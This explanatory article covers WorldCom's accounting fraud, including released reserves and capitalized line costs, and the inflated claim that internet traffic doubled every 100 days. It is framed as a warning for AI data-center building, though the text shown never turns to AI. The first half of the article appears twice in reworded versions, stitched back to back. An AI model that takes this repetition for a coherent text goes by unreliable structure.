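# WorldCom's collapse and the telecom fiber glut as a warning for AI data-center building

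## How WorldCom grew, hid its costs and went bankrupt

WorldCom was the second-largest long-distance telephone company in the United States and, through its subsidiary UUNET, a leading carrier of internet traffic. It filed for bankruptcy on July 21, 2002, less than a month after admitting that its accounts were false. The filing, then the largest in American history, came late in a wider collapse of the telecom industry, whose companies had spent the late 1990s laying optical fiber for traffic that grew more slowly than they expected. *The Great Telecom Implosion* (Starr, 2002) reports that by September 2002, 23 telecom companies had gone bankrupt and the industry had lost half a million jobs and about $2 trillion in share value.

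### Growth paid for in shares

WorldCom began in 1983 as Long Distance Discount Services, a reseller that bought capacity wholesale from carriers such as AT&T and sold calls over it. Its chief executive, Bernard Ebbers, expanded it by buying other companies, usually with newly issued shares. The fullest account is *Report of Investigation* (2003) by Beresford, Katzenbach and Rogers, three directors who joined the board after the scandal broke and investigated it from inside.

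The Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened local telephone service to competition and required the established local companies to lease parts of their networks to rivals. Carriers then raced to sell local calls, long-distance calls and data as one package, and each had to build or buy whatever it lacked. In late 1996 WorldCom bought MFS for $12.4 billion. MFS had local lines in cities and had recently acquired UUNET, which owned an important part of the internet's backbone (the high-capacity long-distance links that carry traffic between cities and networks). In September 1998 WorldCom paid nearly $40 billion, only $7 billion of it in cash, for MCI, whose revenue was more than two and a half times WorldCom's.

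Paying in shares worked as long as the share price kept rising. Each purchase added the target's revenue to WorldCom's, and reported growth exceeded 50% a year in 16 of the 23 quarters from early 1994 to the autumn of 1999. Investors bid the shares up from about $8 to about $48 over the same period, so the next target cost fewer shares. But as WorldCom grew, it needed bigger purchases to keep growing at the same rate. Ebbers tried to acquire Sprint, the third-largest long-distance carrier, in a merger valued at $115 billion. The Justice Department objected on antitrust grounds, and the two companies abandoned the merger in July 2000. Witnesses told Beresford and colleagues that Ebbers seemed to have no strategy after that.

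### Empty lines and two ways of hiding their cost

WorldCom's largest expense was line costs, the money it paid to carry calls and data. Most of this went to other carriers for the use of their networks. A call from Chicago to Paris might start on a local company's line, cross WorldCom's network and finish on a French carrier's network, and WorldCom would owe both companies. Line costs made up about half of WorldCom's expenses, so Wall Street analysts closely watched them as a percentage of revenue.

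Accountants treat a fee of this kind differently from the purchase of a cable. Spending on long-lived assets such as cables, buildings or computers is capital expenditure, or capex. The buyer capitalizes the cost, or records it as an asset, and then deducts it from profit gradually over the years it expects to use the asset, known as its useful life. The yearly deduction is called depreciation. If a carrier pays $100 million for a cable it expects to use for 20 years, this year's profit falls by $5 million. If it pays $100 million to rent a cable for a year, profit falls by the full $100 million. Booking the rent as if it were a purchase would raise this year's profit by $95 million and lower profit in later years, though the carrier would have spent the same amount of cash.

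Employees told Beresford and colleagues that WorldCom's senior managers cared little about costs before 2000. Engineers worried about running short of capacity for whatever business the sales force might bring in, so the company signed long leases at fixed rates and invested in an ocean cable. Customer traffic then fell short, and by mid-2000 WorldCom was paying for leased lines that were mostly idle, under contracts with heavy penalties for leaving early. Meanwhile, new entrants and failing carriers cut their prices sharply. WorldCom's line costs were rising toward half of its revenue.

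At first the finance staff hid this with reserves. Other carriers' bills could arrive months late, so each month WorldCom estimated what it owed, counted that as an expense and set up a reserve (an "accrual") for the bill. If it reserved $100 million and later found that it needed only $92 million, it could properly release the other $8 million, which reduced line costs for the quarter of the release. WorldCom's staff released reserves without checking whether the money was still needed. They also saved up surpluses for bad quarters and used reserves meant for taxes and unpaid customer bills. For one release of $239 million, the only support on file was a Post-it Note with the number written on it. For another, of $370 million, a manager refused even to provide the account number, and a colleague got it from a junior analyst. These releases reduced reported line costs by about $3.3 billion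 in 1999 and 2000. By the end of 2000, WorldCom had little left to release.

In the first quarter of 2001, Scott Sullivan, the chief financial officer, and David Myers, the controller, wanted to bring line costs back to 41% of revenue, their level a year earlier. That level had depended on released reserves. The accountants who tracked domestic line costs calculated that matching it honestly would take cuts of $2.2 billion a year, and staff who worked on the plan regarded it as fantasy. On April 17, after the quarter had ended with line costs at about 50% of revenue, operating managers reported that they could find nothing more to cut.

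Three days later a manager in general accounting booked an entry removing $771 million from line costs, working from a single page of amounts and account numbers on which the sum was labeled "prepaid capacity". After transfers between accounts, $544 million was recorded on the balance sheet as construction in progress, and a release from an ocean-cable reserve covered the other $227 million. On April 26 WorldCom announced line costs of $4.108 billion, or 42% of revenue. With the $771 million put back, they come to $4.879 billion, or the 50% of revenue that the managers had reported. The entry also inflated capital spending. WorldCom told investors it had invested $2.235 billion in the quarter when it had spent $1.691 billion.

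Everyone in the finance department must have realized that the accounting rules did not clearly allow WorldCom to capitalize line costs. Tony Minert, a manager, had proposed something similar in July 2000, and Buddy Yates, the director of general accounting, had replied that he and Myers could find no support for it in accounting guidelines. The company's written policy also forbade it. The department still capitalized $3.5 billion of line costs over five consecutive quarters. Without those entries, WorldCom would have reported a pre-tax loss in three of those quarters.

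Beresford and colleagues put WorldCom's improper reductions of line costs at about $7.3 billion, most of it from the released reserves and the capitalized costs. Their total for false or unsupported entries of every kind, including these reductions, is about $9.25 billion.

| Improper entries, $ millions | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 | First quarter 2002 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line costs | 598 | 2,870 | 3,063 | 798 | 7,329 |
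| Revenue | 205 | 328 | 358 | 67 | 958 |
| Selling and administrative costs | 46 | 283 | 181 | 25 | 535 |
| Other | 89 | 393 | −4 | −50 | 428 |
| All entries | 938 | 3,874 | 3,598 | 840 | 9,250 |

The revenue figure in the table is small compared with WorldCom's sales of roughly $110 billion over the period, but small amounts were enough to raise a disappointing growth rate to double digits. The table leaves out a further $1.1 billion of revenue that the investigators' accounting advisers had doubts about.

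### Discovery, defense and bankruptcy

WorldCom's internal auditors, led by Cynthia Cooper, came close to discovering the hidden costs in late 2001. For a review of capital spending, they received a chart that listed $2.3 billion under "Corporate", compared with $2.9 billion for the group that ran the entire network. One of them asked what the corporate projects were. The next version of the chart omitted most of the $2.3 billion. The auditors, who were reviewing operations rather than the financial statements, did not pursue the matter.

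In May 2002 the internal auditors returned to the subject ahead of schedule. Sullivan asked them to wait until the third quarter, but they continued. Gene Morse, one of the auditors, soon found the entries in the ledger, which stood out because they were very large, round numbers. On June 17 Myers admitted to Cooper that there was no support for the entries and said he would not make any up.

The board gave Sullivan until the following Monday to defend the accounting in writing, and he produced a two-page "White Paper". He wrote that WorldCom had spent billions of dollars on its internet network because management believed demand would keep growing eightfold a year, a pace close to UUNET's claim that internet traffic doubled every 100 days. WorldCom had leased capacity expecting revenue to follow, and Sullivan argued that it should defer the expense until the revenue came. Accountants do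 try to match costs with the revenue they produce, and some directors without accounting training found his argument reasonable.

KPMG (the new outside auditor), Arthur Andersen (the old one) and the investigators' own advisers all concluded that the line lease payments were operating expenses. Beresford and colleagues wrote that it was not even a close call. A lease payment for March buys the use of a line in March, so nothing is left to carry forward when the month ends, whether or not any traffic used the line. Line-cost managers had identified about $971 million of costs that might be deferred for all of 2001, and many of their colleagues thought even that was aggressive. WorldCom capitalized almost $2.7 billion that year, and recorded some of it in accounts for furniture and fixtures. The only consistent result of the entries was that reported line costs came to 42% of revenue.

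Andersen withdrew its audit opinion for 2001 on June 24, and the board fired Sullivan. On June 25 WorldCom announced that it had wrongly moved $3.852 billion from line costs to assets, the figure most early news reports used. It entered bankruptcy in July with $41 billion of debt (Sadka, 2006, *The Economic Consequences of Accounting Fraud in Product Markets*). The company later wrote off about $80 billion of assets. The capitalized line costs can account for only about $3.5 billion of that. Most of the rest must have been legitimate assets, such as network equipment and the premiums paid for acquired companies, that were now worth far less than their recorded value.

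Myers pleaded guilty in September 2002, and two members of the accounting staff, Betty Vinson and Troy Normand, did so in October. Sullivan also pleaded guilty, testified against Ebbers and received a five-year prison sentence (Walsh, 2021, *The Trickle-Down Tragedy of Corporate Fraud*). The board's investigators had found no direct evidence beyond Sullivan's word that Ebbers knew about the capitalized costs. A federal jury convicted Ebbers of fraud and conspiracy in March 2005, and the judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

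### Which came first

WorldCom leased the capacity during the boom years. Traffic fell short of expectations in 2000, and in 2001 the company moved the lease costs onto its balance sheet. An internal report that Sullivan and Myers received put the true ratio of line costs to revenue at 48% to 51% in late 2001. Sprint's ratio averaged a little over 49% across the downturn. WorldCom's real costs were therefore much like those of a competitor in the same slump, and the fraud consisted largely of reporting lower ones.

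Overbuilding explains why the cheating had to become so large, but not why it started. The first improper releases date from 1999, when the shares were still high and the empty lines had not yet become a crisis. They were meant to meet the expectations that a decade of acquisitions had created. Ebbers also had a private reason to care about the share price, because he had borrowed heavily against WorldCom shares and lenders could demand more money if the price fell.

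Sidak's *The Failure of Good Intentions*, a 2003 article in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, points out that the excess capacity arose in long-distance networks, which the government hardly regulated. The new local carriers built little, while the government regulated their access to existing lines in detail. Although Sidak was a severe critic of the rules, his evidence fits poorly with the Manhattan Institute's *Telecom undone*, which blames the overbuilding on the way the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the industry's regulator, carried out the 1996 Act.

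### What the false figures did to rivals

Sidak argues that WorldCom damaged the whole industry, partly through its traffic claims and partly through its accounts. On the accounts, he reasons that a carrier decides how much to spend on winning a customer by estimating the revenue the customer will bring in, less line costs. If the second-largest company in the market reports line costs of 42%, a rival at 49% will conclude that customers are worth more than it thought, or that its own managers are incompetent. It then overpays for customers, cuts prices or expands. Sprint's chief executive, William Esrey, described this reaction: "We kept asking ourselves what we were doing wrong". C. Michael Armstrong of AT&T blamed WorldCom's figures for AT&T's layoffs, a ruinous price war and the company's break-up. His claim prompted the research in *Oligopoly, Disclosure, and Earnings Management* (Harvard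 Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2010). Both men were defending their own records, and Sidak discloses that several telecommunications companies retained him to analyze the WorldCom case before his article appeared.

Sidak estimated the harm by measuring how far other companies' shares fell, beyond the general market, when WorldCom confessed. AT&T and Sprint lost 5% over three days, or $2.5 billion, and equipment makers lost 4.2%, or $5.3 billion, for a total of $7.8 billion. I would not rely on this total because the equipment makers' three-day loss, which makes up two-thirds of it, is not statistically significant in Sidak's table.

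## How WorldCom grew, hid its costs and went bankrupt

WorldCom was the second-largest long-distance telephone company in the United States and, through its subsidiary UUNET, a leading carrier of internet traffic. It filed for bankruptcy on July 21, 2002, less than a month after admitting that its accounts were false. The bankruptcy was then the largest in American history. It came late in a general collapse of the telecommunications industry, whose companies had spent the late 1990s laying optical fiber for traffic that grew more slowly than they expected. *The Great Telecom Implosion* (Starr, 2002) counted 23 bankrupt telecom companies, half a million lost jobs and about $2 trillion in lost share value by September 2002.

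### Growth paid for in shares

WorldCom began in 1983 as Long Distance Discount Services, which bought capacity wholesale from the big carriers and sold calls over it. Its chief executive, Bernard Ebbers, expanded it by buying other companies, often with newly issued shares. *Report of Investigation* (2003) is the fullest account, written by Beresford, Katzenbach and Rogers, three directors who were new to the board when it asked them to investigate the scandal.

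The Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened local telephone service to competition and required the established local companies to lease parts of their networks to rivals. Carriers then competed to sell local calls, long-distance calls and data as one package, and each had to build or buy whatever it lacked. In late 1996 WorldCom bought MFS for $12.4 billion. MFS sold local service and had recently acquired UUNET, which owned an important part of the internet's backbone (the high-capacity long-distance links that carry traffic between cities and networks). In September 1998 WorldCom bought MCI, whose revenue was more than two and a half times its own, for nearly $40 billion, of which only $7 billion was cash.

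Paying in shares worked as long as the share price kept rising. Each purchase added the target's revenue to WorldCom's, and reported growth was above 50% a year in 16 of the 23 quarters from early 1994 to the autumn of 1999. Investors bid the shares up from about $8 to about $48 over the same period, so WorldCom could buy the next target with fewer shares. But as WorldCom grew, it needed bigger purchases to keep growing at the same rate. Ebbers tried to merge with Sprint, the third-largest long-distance carrier, in a deal valued at $115 billion. The Justice Department objected on antitrust grounds, and the two companies abandoned the merger in July 2000. Witnesses told Beresford and colleagues that Ebbers seemed to have no strategy after that.

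### Empty lines and two ways of hiding their cost

Line costs were WorldCom's largest expense, making up about half of the total. These were the costs of carrying calls and data, mostly fees paid to other carriers for using their networks. A call from Chicago to Paris might start on a local company's line, cross WorldCom's network and finish on a French carrier's, and WorldCom would owe fees to both companies. Wall Street analysts closely watched line costs as a percentage of revenue.

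Accountants treat a fee of this kind differently from the purchase of a cable. Spending on long-lived assets such as cables, buildings or computers is capital expenditure, or capex. The buyer capitalizes the cost, meaning that it records the payment as an asset, and then charges it against profit over the asset's useful life, the number of years the owner expects to use it. The yearly charge is called depreciation. If a carrier pays $100 million for a cable it expects to use for 20 years, this year's profit falls by $5 million. If it pays $100 million to rent another company's cable for a year, this year's profit falls by the full $100 million. Booking the rent as a purchase would raise this year's profit by $95 million and reduce profit in later years, though the cash paid would be the same.

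Employees told Beresford and colleagues that WorldCom's senior managers cared little about costs before 2000. Engineers worried about running short of capacity for new sales, so the company signed long fixed-rate leases and invested in an ocean cable. But customer traffic fell short, and by mid-2000 WorldCom was paying for leased lines that it barely used and would have owed heavy penalties for ending the leases early. Meanwhile, new entrants and failing carriers were cutting their prices sharply. WorldCom's line costs were rising toward half of its revenue.

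At first the finance staff hid this by releasing reserves. Other carriers' bills could arrive months late, so each month WorldCom estimated what it owed, counted that as an expense and set up a reserve (an "accrual") for the bill. If it reserved $100 million and later found that it needed only $92 million, it could properly release the other $8 million, which reduced that quarter's line costs. But WorldCom's staff released reserves without checking whether the company still needed them. They also kept surplus reserves to release in bad quarters, and used reserves meant for taxes and unpaid customer bills to reduce line costs. For one release of $239 million, the only support on file was a Post-it Note with the amount on it. For another, of $370 million, a manager refused even to provide the account number, and a colleague got it from a junior analyst. These releases took about $3.3 billion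 off reported line costs in 1999 and 2000, and by the end of 2000 there was little left to release.

For the first quarter of 2001, Scott Sullivan, the chief financial officer, and David Myers, the controller, wanted line costs back at 41% of revenue. The ratio had been 41% a year earlier, but that figure had depended on released reserves. The accountants who tracked domestic line costs calculated that matching it would take cuts of $2.2 billion a year, and staff assigned to the plan regarded the plan as fantasy. On April 17, after the quarter had ended, operating managers reported that they could find nothing more to cut, with line costs at about 50% of revenue.

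Three days later a manager in general accounting booked an entry removing $771 million from line costs, working from a single page of amounts and account numbers that labeled the sum "prepaid capacity". After further transfers, $544 million of it ended up on the balance sheet as construction in progress, and a release from an ocean-cable reserve covered the other $227 million. On April 26 WorldCom announced line costs of $4.108 billion, or 42% of revenue. Without the entry they would have been $4.879 billion, matching the managers' figure of 50%. The entry also inflated reported capital spending. WorldCom told investors it had invested $2.235 billion in the quarter when it had spent $1.691 billion. Sales representatives from Nortel, an equipment maker, later asked why they were not getting their fair share of WorldCom's capital spending.

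In July 2000, a manager named Tony Minert proposed something very close to capitalizing line costs. Buddy Yates, the director of general accounting, replied that he and Myers could find no support for it in accounting guidelines. Company policy also forbade capitalizing line costs, but WorldCom later capitalized $3.5 billion of them over five consecutive quarters. Without those entries, it would have reported a pre-tax loss in three of those quarters.

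Beresford and colleagues put WorldCom's improper reductions of line costs at about $7.3 billion, most of it from the released reserves and the capitalized costs. They put false or unsupported entries of every kind at about $9.25 billion.

| Improper entries, $ millions | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 | First quarter 2002 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line costs | 598 | 2,870 | 3,063 | 798 | 7,329 |
| Revenue | 205 | 328 | 358 | 67 | 958 |
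| Selling and administrative costs | 46 | 283 | 181 | 25 | 535 |
| Other | 89 | 393 | −4 | −50 | 428 |
| All entries | 938 | 3,874 | 3,598 | 840 | 9,250 |

The revenue figure in the table is small compared with WorldCom's sales of roughly $110 billion over the period, but small amounts were enough to raise a disappointing growth rate to double digits. The table leaves out a further $1.1 billion of revenue that the investigators' accounting advisers had doubts about.

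### Discovery, defense and bankruptcy

WorldCom's internal auditors, led by Cynthia Cooper, came close to discovering the hidden costs in late 2001. A chart they received for a review of capital spending listed $2.3 billion under "Corporate", compared with $2.9 billion for the group that ran the entire network. One of the auditors asked what the corporate projects were. The next version of the chart omitted most of the $2.3 billion. The auditors, who were reviewing operations and not the financial statements, did not pursue the discrepancy.

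In May 2002 the auditors returned to the subject earlier than planned. Sullivan asked them to wait until the third quarter, but they continued. Gene Morse, one of the auditors, soon found the entries in the ledger because they were enormous and in round numbers. On June 17 Myers admitted to Cooper that nothing supported the entries and said he would not make up a justification.

The board gave Sullivan a few days to defend the accounting in writing, and he produced a two-page "White Paper". He wrote that WorldCom had spent billions of dollars on its internet network because management believed demand would keep growing eightfold a year, a belief similar to UUNET's claim that internet traffic doubled every 100 days. The company had leased capacity expecting revenue to follow. Since the revenue had not yet come, Sullivan argued, WorldCom should postpone recording the expense until it did. Accountants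 do have a principle of matching costs with the revenue they produce, and the argument seemed reasonable to some directors without accounting training.

Both KPMG, the new outside auditor, and its predecessor, Arthur Andersen, concluded that these costs were operating expenses, as did the investigators' advisers. Beresford and colleagues wrote that it was not even a close call. A lease payment for March buys the use of a line only for March, whether or not any traffic comes, so nothing remains to carry forward. The amounts didn't match WorldCom's explanation either. Line-cost managers had identified about $971 million of costs that the company might defer over all of 2001, and employees thought many of those items were hard to justify. WorldCom capitalized almost $2.7 billion that year. Some of it went into accounts for furniture and fixtures, and the entries were consistent only in producing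 a ratio of 42%.

Andersen withdrew its audit opinion for 2001 on June 24, and the board fired Sullivan. On June 25 WorldCom announced that it had wrongly moved $3.852 billion from line costs to assets. It entered bankruptcy in July with $41 billion of debt (Sadka 2006, *The Economic Consequences of Accounting Fraud in Product Markets*). The company later wrote off about $80 billion of assets. The capitalized line costs can account for only about $3.5 billion of that. Most of the rest must have been legitimately recorded assets, such as network equipment and the premiums paid for acquired companies, that were now worth far less than their recorded value.

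Myers pleaded guilty in September 2002, and two members of the accounting staff, Betty Vinson and Troy Normand, did so in October. Sullivan also pleaded guilty, testified against Ebbers and received a five-year prison sentence. *The Trickle-Down Tragedy of Corporate Fraud* (Walsh, 2021) compares that sentence with the losses of ordinary employees. The board's investigators had found no direct evidence that Ebbers knew about the capitalized costs, apart from Sullivan's claim that he did. A federal jury convicted Ebbers of fraud and conspiracy in March 2005, and the judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

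### Which came first

WorldCom leased the capacity during the boom years, traffic fell short of expectations in 2000, and in 2001 the company disguised the lease costs by moving them onto its balance sheet. An internal report that Sullivan and Myers received put the true ratio of line costs to revenue at 48% to 51% in late 2001. Sprint's ratio averaged a little over 49% across the downturn. WorldCom's real costs thus looked much like those of a competitor in the same slump, and the fraud consisted largely of reporting them as lower.

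Overbuilding explains much of why the cheating had to become so large, but not why it started. The first improper releases date from 1999, when the shares were still high and the empty lines had not yet become a crisis. WorldCom was then trying to meet expectations that years of acquisitions had created. Ebbers also had a personal reason to care, because he had borrowed heavily against WorldCom shares and his lenders could demand more money if the price fell.

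The way the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the industry's regulator, carried out the 1996 Act does not explain the surplus well, although the Manhattan Institute's *Telecom undone* blames it for the industry's troubles. Sidak's *The Failure of Good Intentions*, a 2003 article in the *Yale Journal on Regulation* by a severe critic of the FCC's rules, points out that the excess capacity arose in long-distance networks, which the government hardly regulated, while the new local carriers, whose access to existing lines it regulated in detail, built little.

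Sidak also suggests that false accounts helped WorldCom use its overvalued shares to buy companies. This could be true only of the last purchases, because $59 billion of the $66.5 billion of acquisitions in Sidak's list closed before 1999, the year of the earliest false entries that the board's investigators found.

### What the false figures did to rivals

Sidak argues more broadly that WorldCom damaged the whole industry, through its accounts as well as its traffic claims. He reasons that the accounts misled rivals because a carrier decides how much to spend on winning a customer by estimating what the customer will bring in, less line costs. If the market's number two reports line costs of 42%, a rival at 49% will conclude that customers are worth more than it thought, or that its own managers are doing badly. It then overpays for customers, cuts prices or expands. Sprint's chief executive,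 William Esrey, recalled that "we kept asking ourselves what we were doing wrong". C. Michael Armstrong of AT&T blamed WorldCom's figures for AT&T's layoffs, a ruinous price war and the company's break-up. His claim prompted the research in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Oligopoly, Disclosure, and Earnings Management* (2010). Both executives were defending their own records, and Sidak discloses that he worked on the WorldCom case for several telecommunications companies.

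Sidak estimated the harm from how far other companies' shares fell, relative to the overall market, when WorldCom admitted the fraud. AT&T and Sprint lost 5% over three days, or $2.5 billion, and equipment makers lost 4.2%, or $5.3 billion, for a total of $7.8 billion. This estimate is shaky because the equipment makers' loss, which makes up two-thirds of it, is not statistically significant in Sidak's own table, though it is when Cisco, the largest of them, is left out. The method also measures how investors reacted to news of the fraud, not what the fraud had led rivals to do over the previous three years.

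Sadka, who studied the market in those years, argued that a company claiming to be unusually efficient has to cut prices and hold on to customers, or somebody will notice that its behavior doesn't match its claims. Market shares were consistent with this. Between 1999 and 2001 AT&T's share fell from 40.4% to 37.5% and Sprint's from 9.8% to 9.3%, while WorldCom, with the worst real results of the three, slipped only from 23.7% to 23.5%. Average revenue from a minute of interstate calling, steady at 11 cents from 1997 to 1999, was 8 cents in 2001. But prices would have fallen anyway, because the regional Bell telephone companies were entering long distance and carriers near failure were slashing their rates. Sadka's rough model estimated that the fraud cost WorldCom itself about $49 billion a year and all its competitors together about $500 million. The estimate rests on a demand curve drawn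 through two years of data, and even as an order of magnitude it offers little support for Armstrong's claim.

The evidence that WorldCom's fraud affected regulators' decisions is even thinner. The FCC used carriers' filings to set fees and the prices of leased lines, and WorldCom's filings were false. Sidak lists decisions that bad data could have distorted but doesn't show that it changed any of them. The FCC did not tighten its rules against such fraud afterward, according to Lavey (2006) in *Responses by the Federal Communications Commission to WorldCom's Accounting Fraud*.

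As for investment, Beatty, Liao and Yu (2011), in *The Spillover Effect of Fraudulent Financial Reporting on Peer Firms' Investments*, compared the capex of close competitors of Fortune 500 companies that committed accounting fraud with that of firms in neighboring industries. Competitors invested about 20% more in the first and second years after a fraud began, but not before it began or after it ended. The effect appeared only when the fraud involved revenue, presumably because false sales suggest demand that competitors can pursue. About a tenth of WorldCom's false entries were revenue. Those entries propped up the growth rate that Ebbers advertised, and they may have kept some rivals building for too long. But they came too late to have started the building boom. Annual investment in telecom infrastructure more than doubled between 1996 and 2000, according to a figure that Beatty and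 colleagues cite, and for most of that time WorldCom's investigators found nothing false in its books.

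## The claim that traffic doubled every 100 days, and forecasts of AI demand

Unlike WorldCom's false accounts, its claim about internet traffic came early enough to have started the building boom. In 1997, two years before the earliest false entries that the board's investigators found, UUNET's chief scientist, Michael O'Dell, estimated that network traffic was doubling every 100 days. The software company Inktomi printed the estimate in a white paper. Dreazen's 2002 Wall Street Journal article, *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut*, identified that paper as the first formal mention of the figure. John Sidgmore, who ran WorldCom's internet business, and other executives repeated the claim for years.

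The US Commerce Department gave the figure official standing in April 1998, when its report on online business, *The Emerging Digital Economy* (Margherio, Henry and colleagues), listed "Traffic on the Internet has been doubling every 100 days" among its examples of recent growth. Six pages later it attributed the figure to UUNET as an estimate, citing the Inktomi paper, so the department was repeating O'Dell's own number. Dreazen found that WorldCom was the only source for the figure in the Commerce Department and FCC reports that repeated it.

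Later speakers made the claim without mentioning UUNET. Reed Hundt, a former FCC chairman, wrote in a book published in 2000 that data traffic had been doubling every 90 days in 1999. James Crowe, the head of the fiber company Level 3, told financial analysts in 2000 that internet traffic doubled every three or four months, and that the US fiber supply therefore could not possibly meet demand in the next few years. Andrew Odlyzko, who quotes both men in *Internet growth*, was one of the first people to question the claim. He was a researcher at AT&T Labs and later at the University of Minnesota. By 2002 Hundt was telling Dreazen that there had never been enough traffic to justify all the networks.

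### What the claim implied

Traffic that doubles every 100 days doubles 3.65 times a year, so it grows by a factor of about 12.6 each year and roughly 25,000 in four years. Odlyzko and a colleague, Kerry Coffman, estimated how much traffic US backbones carried. The table compares their estimates, from Odlyzko's slides *Internet growth myths*, with what traffic would have been if it had doubled every 100 days from the same starting point.

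| December | Estimated traffic, terabytes a month | Traffic if it had doubled every 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 1997 | 2,500–4,000 | 19,000 |
| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 | 236,000 |
| 1999 | 10,000–16,000 | 3 million |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 | 37 million |

Traffic grew by a factor of 13 to 23 over the four years, doubling about once a year. The claim that it doubled every 100 days overstated this growth by a factor of at least 1,000. Coffman and Odlyzko extrapolated their figures from limited evidence, and Odlyzko thought the best statistics were probably the unpublished ones that the Justice Department collected when it reviewed WorldCom's merger with Sprint. But the uncertainty in their figures is small compared with the error in the claim. RHK, a consulting firm with a higher estimate, had traffic tripling every year, or growing by a factor of 81 in four years.

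The claim that traffic doubled every 100 days had once been nearly true. Backbone traffic grew from 16.3 terabytes a month in December 1994 to about 1,500 two years later, doubling roughly every 112 days. Flat monthly fees and web browsers such as Netscape had turned a network for academics into a consumer service, a change that could happen only once. Growth dropped back to about 100% a year in 1997, the year Inktomi published O'Dell's estimate.

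Anyone could have checked the claim against how much data home users received. Odlyzko started with traffic of roughly 15 terabytes a month in late 1994 and doubled it every three months until the end of 2000, an increase of almost 17 million times. He divided the result among 500 million users, a generous count, and got about 1.5 million bits per second per user, around the clock. Most users had modems that managed 28,000 bits per second at best. They were typically online for less than an hour a day and averaged about 5,000 bits per second while connected, or around 200 bits per second over 24 hours. For the claim to be true, the average user would have had to receive some 7,000 times as much data as a typical modem user did.

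Carriers also applied the internet's growth rate to their entire networks, which would have misled them even if they had the right rate. Odlyzko estimated in *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth* that the internet accounted for only 10% of US long-distance bandwidth at the end of 1997 and was growing 100% a year. Private data lines and voice calls each accounted for 45%, with private lines growing 40% a year and voice 10%. At those rates, total demand would reach about four times its 1997 level in four years, which matches Odlyzko's figure for demand through 2001. A planner who applied the internet's true rate to the entire network would have expected 16 times.

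### Traffic or capacity

In 2002 WorldCom officials told Dreazen that internet traffic had rarely, if ever, doubled every 100 days, and that the figure referred to the capacity of UUNET's backbone. Vint Cerf, an early architect of the internet and by then a senior vice president at WorldCom, called the figure an honest description of the demand UUNET was seeing from internet providers.

A carrier can grow faster than the internet as a whole by winning customers from its rivals, and it can add capacity faster than traffic by building before customers need it. The growth rate of UUNET's capacity is therefore weak evidence of how fast its traffic grew, and weaker evidence of how fast internet traffic grew. In August 2010, Odlyzko asked the North American Network Operators' Group mailing list what its members had believed during the internet bubble. Jessica Yu, who had worked at UUNET, objected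 that O'Dell had been describing UUNET's traffic, not the internet's, and that it was unfair to accuse someone of misleading the public because a prediction based on imperfect statistics had turned out wrong.

Odlyzko answered that O'Dell and Sidgmore had mostly been talking about UUNET's capacity, and that the press and the public had applied the rate to all internet traffic. He could not explain how so many people had made that mistake. At a conference in 1998 Bob Lucky, another industry insider, asked Sidgmore about the growth of traffic, and Sidgmore replied with the growth of capacity, apparently thinking Lucky had asked about that. Other engineers on the list remembered O'Dell saying that traffic doubled every nine months, and one of them reported that O'Dell remembered it that way too. Odlyzko knew of no document from the period that contained that figure.

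The defense explains only some of the statements. Inktomi's paper referred to traffic. In September 2000 UUNET's chief operating officer, Kevin Boyne, told the Washington Post that internet usage had doubled every three months for five years, which would be a millionfold increase.

Even as a claim about capacity, the figure could have been right only briefly. UUNET measured its capacity in OC12-miles, or miles of line running at 622 million bits per second. O'Dell's slides for a talk in May 2000 listed 5,281 OC12-miles in mid-1997, 38,485 in mid-1998 and 268,794 in mid-1999. That is about sevenfold growth a year, or a doubling every 130 days, though O'Dell claimed tenfold growth in the talk. In March 2001 UUNET advertised on its website that it had enough OC12-miles to circle the earth ten times, or about 250,000. Odlyzko calculated from that number that, at eightfold growth a year, UUNET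 would have owned an eighth of a mile of such line at the end of 1994. The website's number is also lower than O'Dell's for mid-1999, so unless the page was out of date or counted something different, the rapid growth had already ended.

By late 2000, O'Dell himself was distinguishing traffic from capacity, writing in an email that traffic doubled each year while capacity grew eightfold. At those rates, the share of the network in use would fall by three-quarters every year, so a network that started half full would be less than 1% full after three years. In 2002, Sullivan cited the same eightfold rate as growth in demand when he defended WorldCom's hidden line costs.

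Revenue was a better measure of demand, and it was available in early 1998. Sidgmore told an interviewer then that WorldCom's internet revenue was about doubling each year, while the bandwidth of UUNET's links was growing tenfold. Coffman and Odlyzko noted the mismatch in *The size and growth rate of the Internet* (1998) and added that UUNET had not cut its prices recently. If prices were steady, paying customers were buying about twice as much as the year before, which was close to the true growth of traffic.

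### Why the error lasted

Until the end of 1994, the National Science Foundation paid for the main US internet backbone and published careful measurements of its traffic. Commercial carriers then took over and treated their traffic figures as trade secrets. CAIDA, a group that studies internet measurement, dated the last real data to 1995 and judged that the true growth rate took five years to show up indirectly, in sales of hardware and bandwidth. In the meantime, according to Laser Focus World's *An unsolved mystery*, market analysts based their totals on incomplete and sometimes inaccurate data from carriers and equipment manufacturers, which stood to gain from a high number.

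The engineers who replied to Odlyzko in 2010 fell roughly into two groups. Those who had joined the industry late, or worked for small providers, tended to take seriously the claim that traffic doubled every 100 days, because their own networks had grown that fast. One had seen a business's traffic rise a thousandfold in two years. Engineers at the large carriers knew by the late 1990s that the claim was inconsistent with what they could learn about UUNET. They could see the traffic it exchanged with their own networks, and they heard from salespeople which customers it had won and from suppliers how much equipment it was receiving. One engineer on the list put the doubling time at large carriers at 9 to 14 months.

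They said almost nothing in public. Odlyzko's summary of the replies gives several reasons. Managers at Genuity, a smaller backbone company, decided against correcting the figure because outsiders might conclude that Genuity was losing market share. Some engineers felt they shouldn't criticize a member of a small profession in front of newcomers. The claim was also useful inside companies, since nobody examined an expansion plan too closely if they believed the internet was growing that fast. One engineer recalled that before the 1995 spurt, engineers had doubled the marketing department's forecasts, but at the height of the boom, the marketers told the engineers to double their own.

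Odlyzko saw the same thing at AT&T. At the end of 2000, the managers of its internet service, WorldNet, were telling customers that internet traffic grew tenfold a year. He persuaded them that it only doubled each year. AT&T's own traffic was growing about fourfold a year, so its market share was doubling when they had thought it was shrinking. Many of them seemed disappointed, because a shrinking share had been a good argument for getting more money from the corporation.

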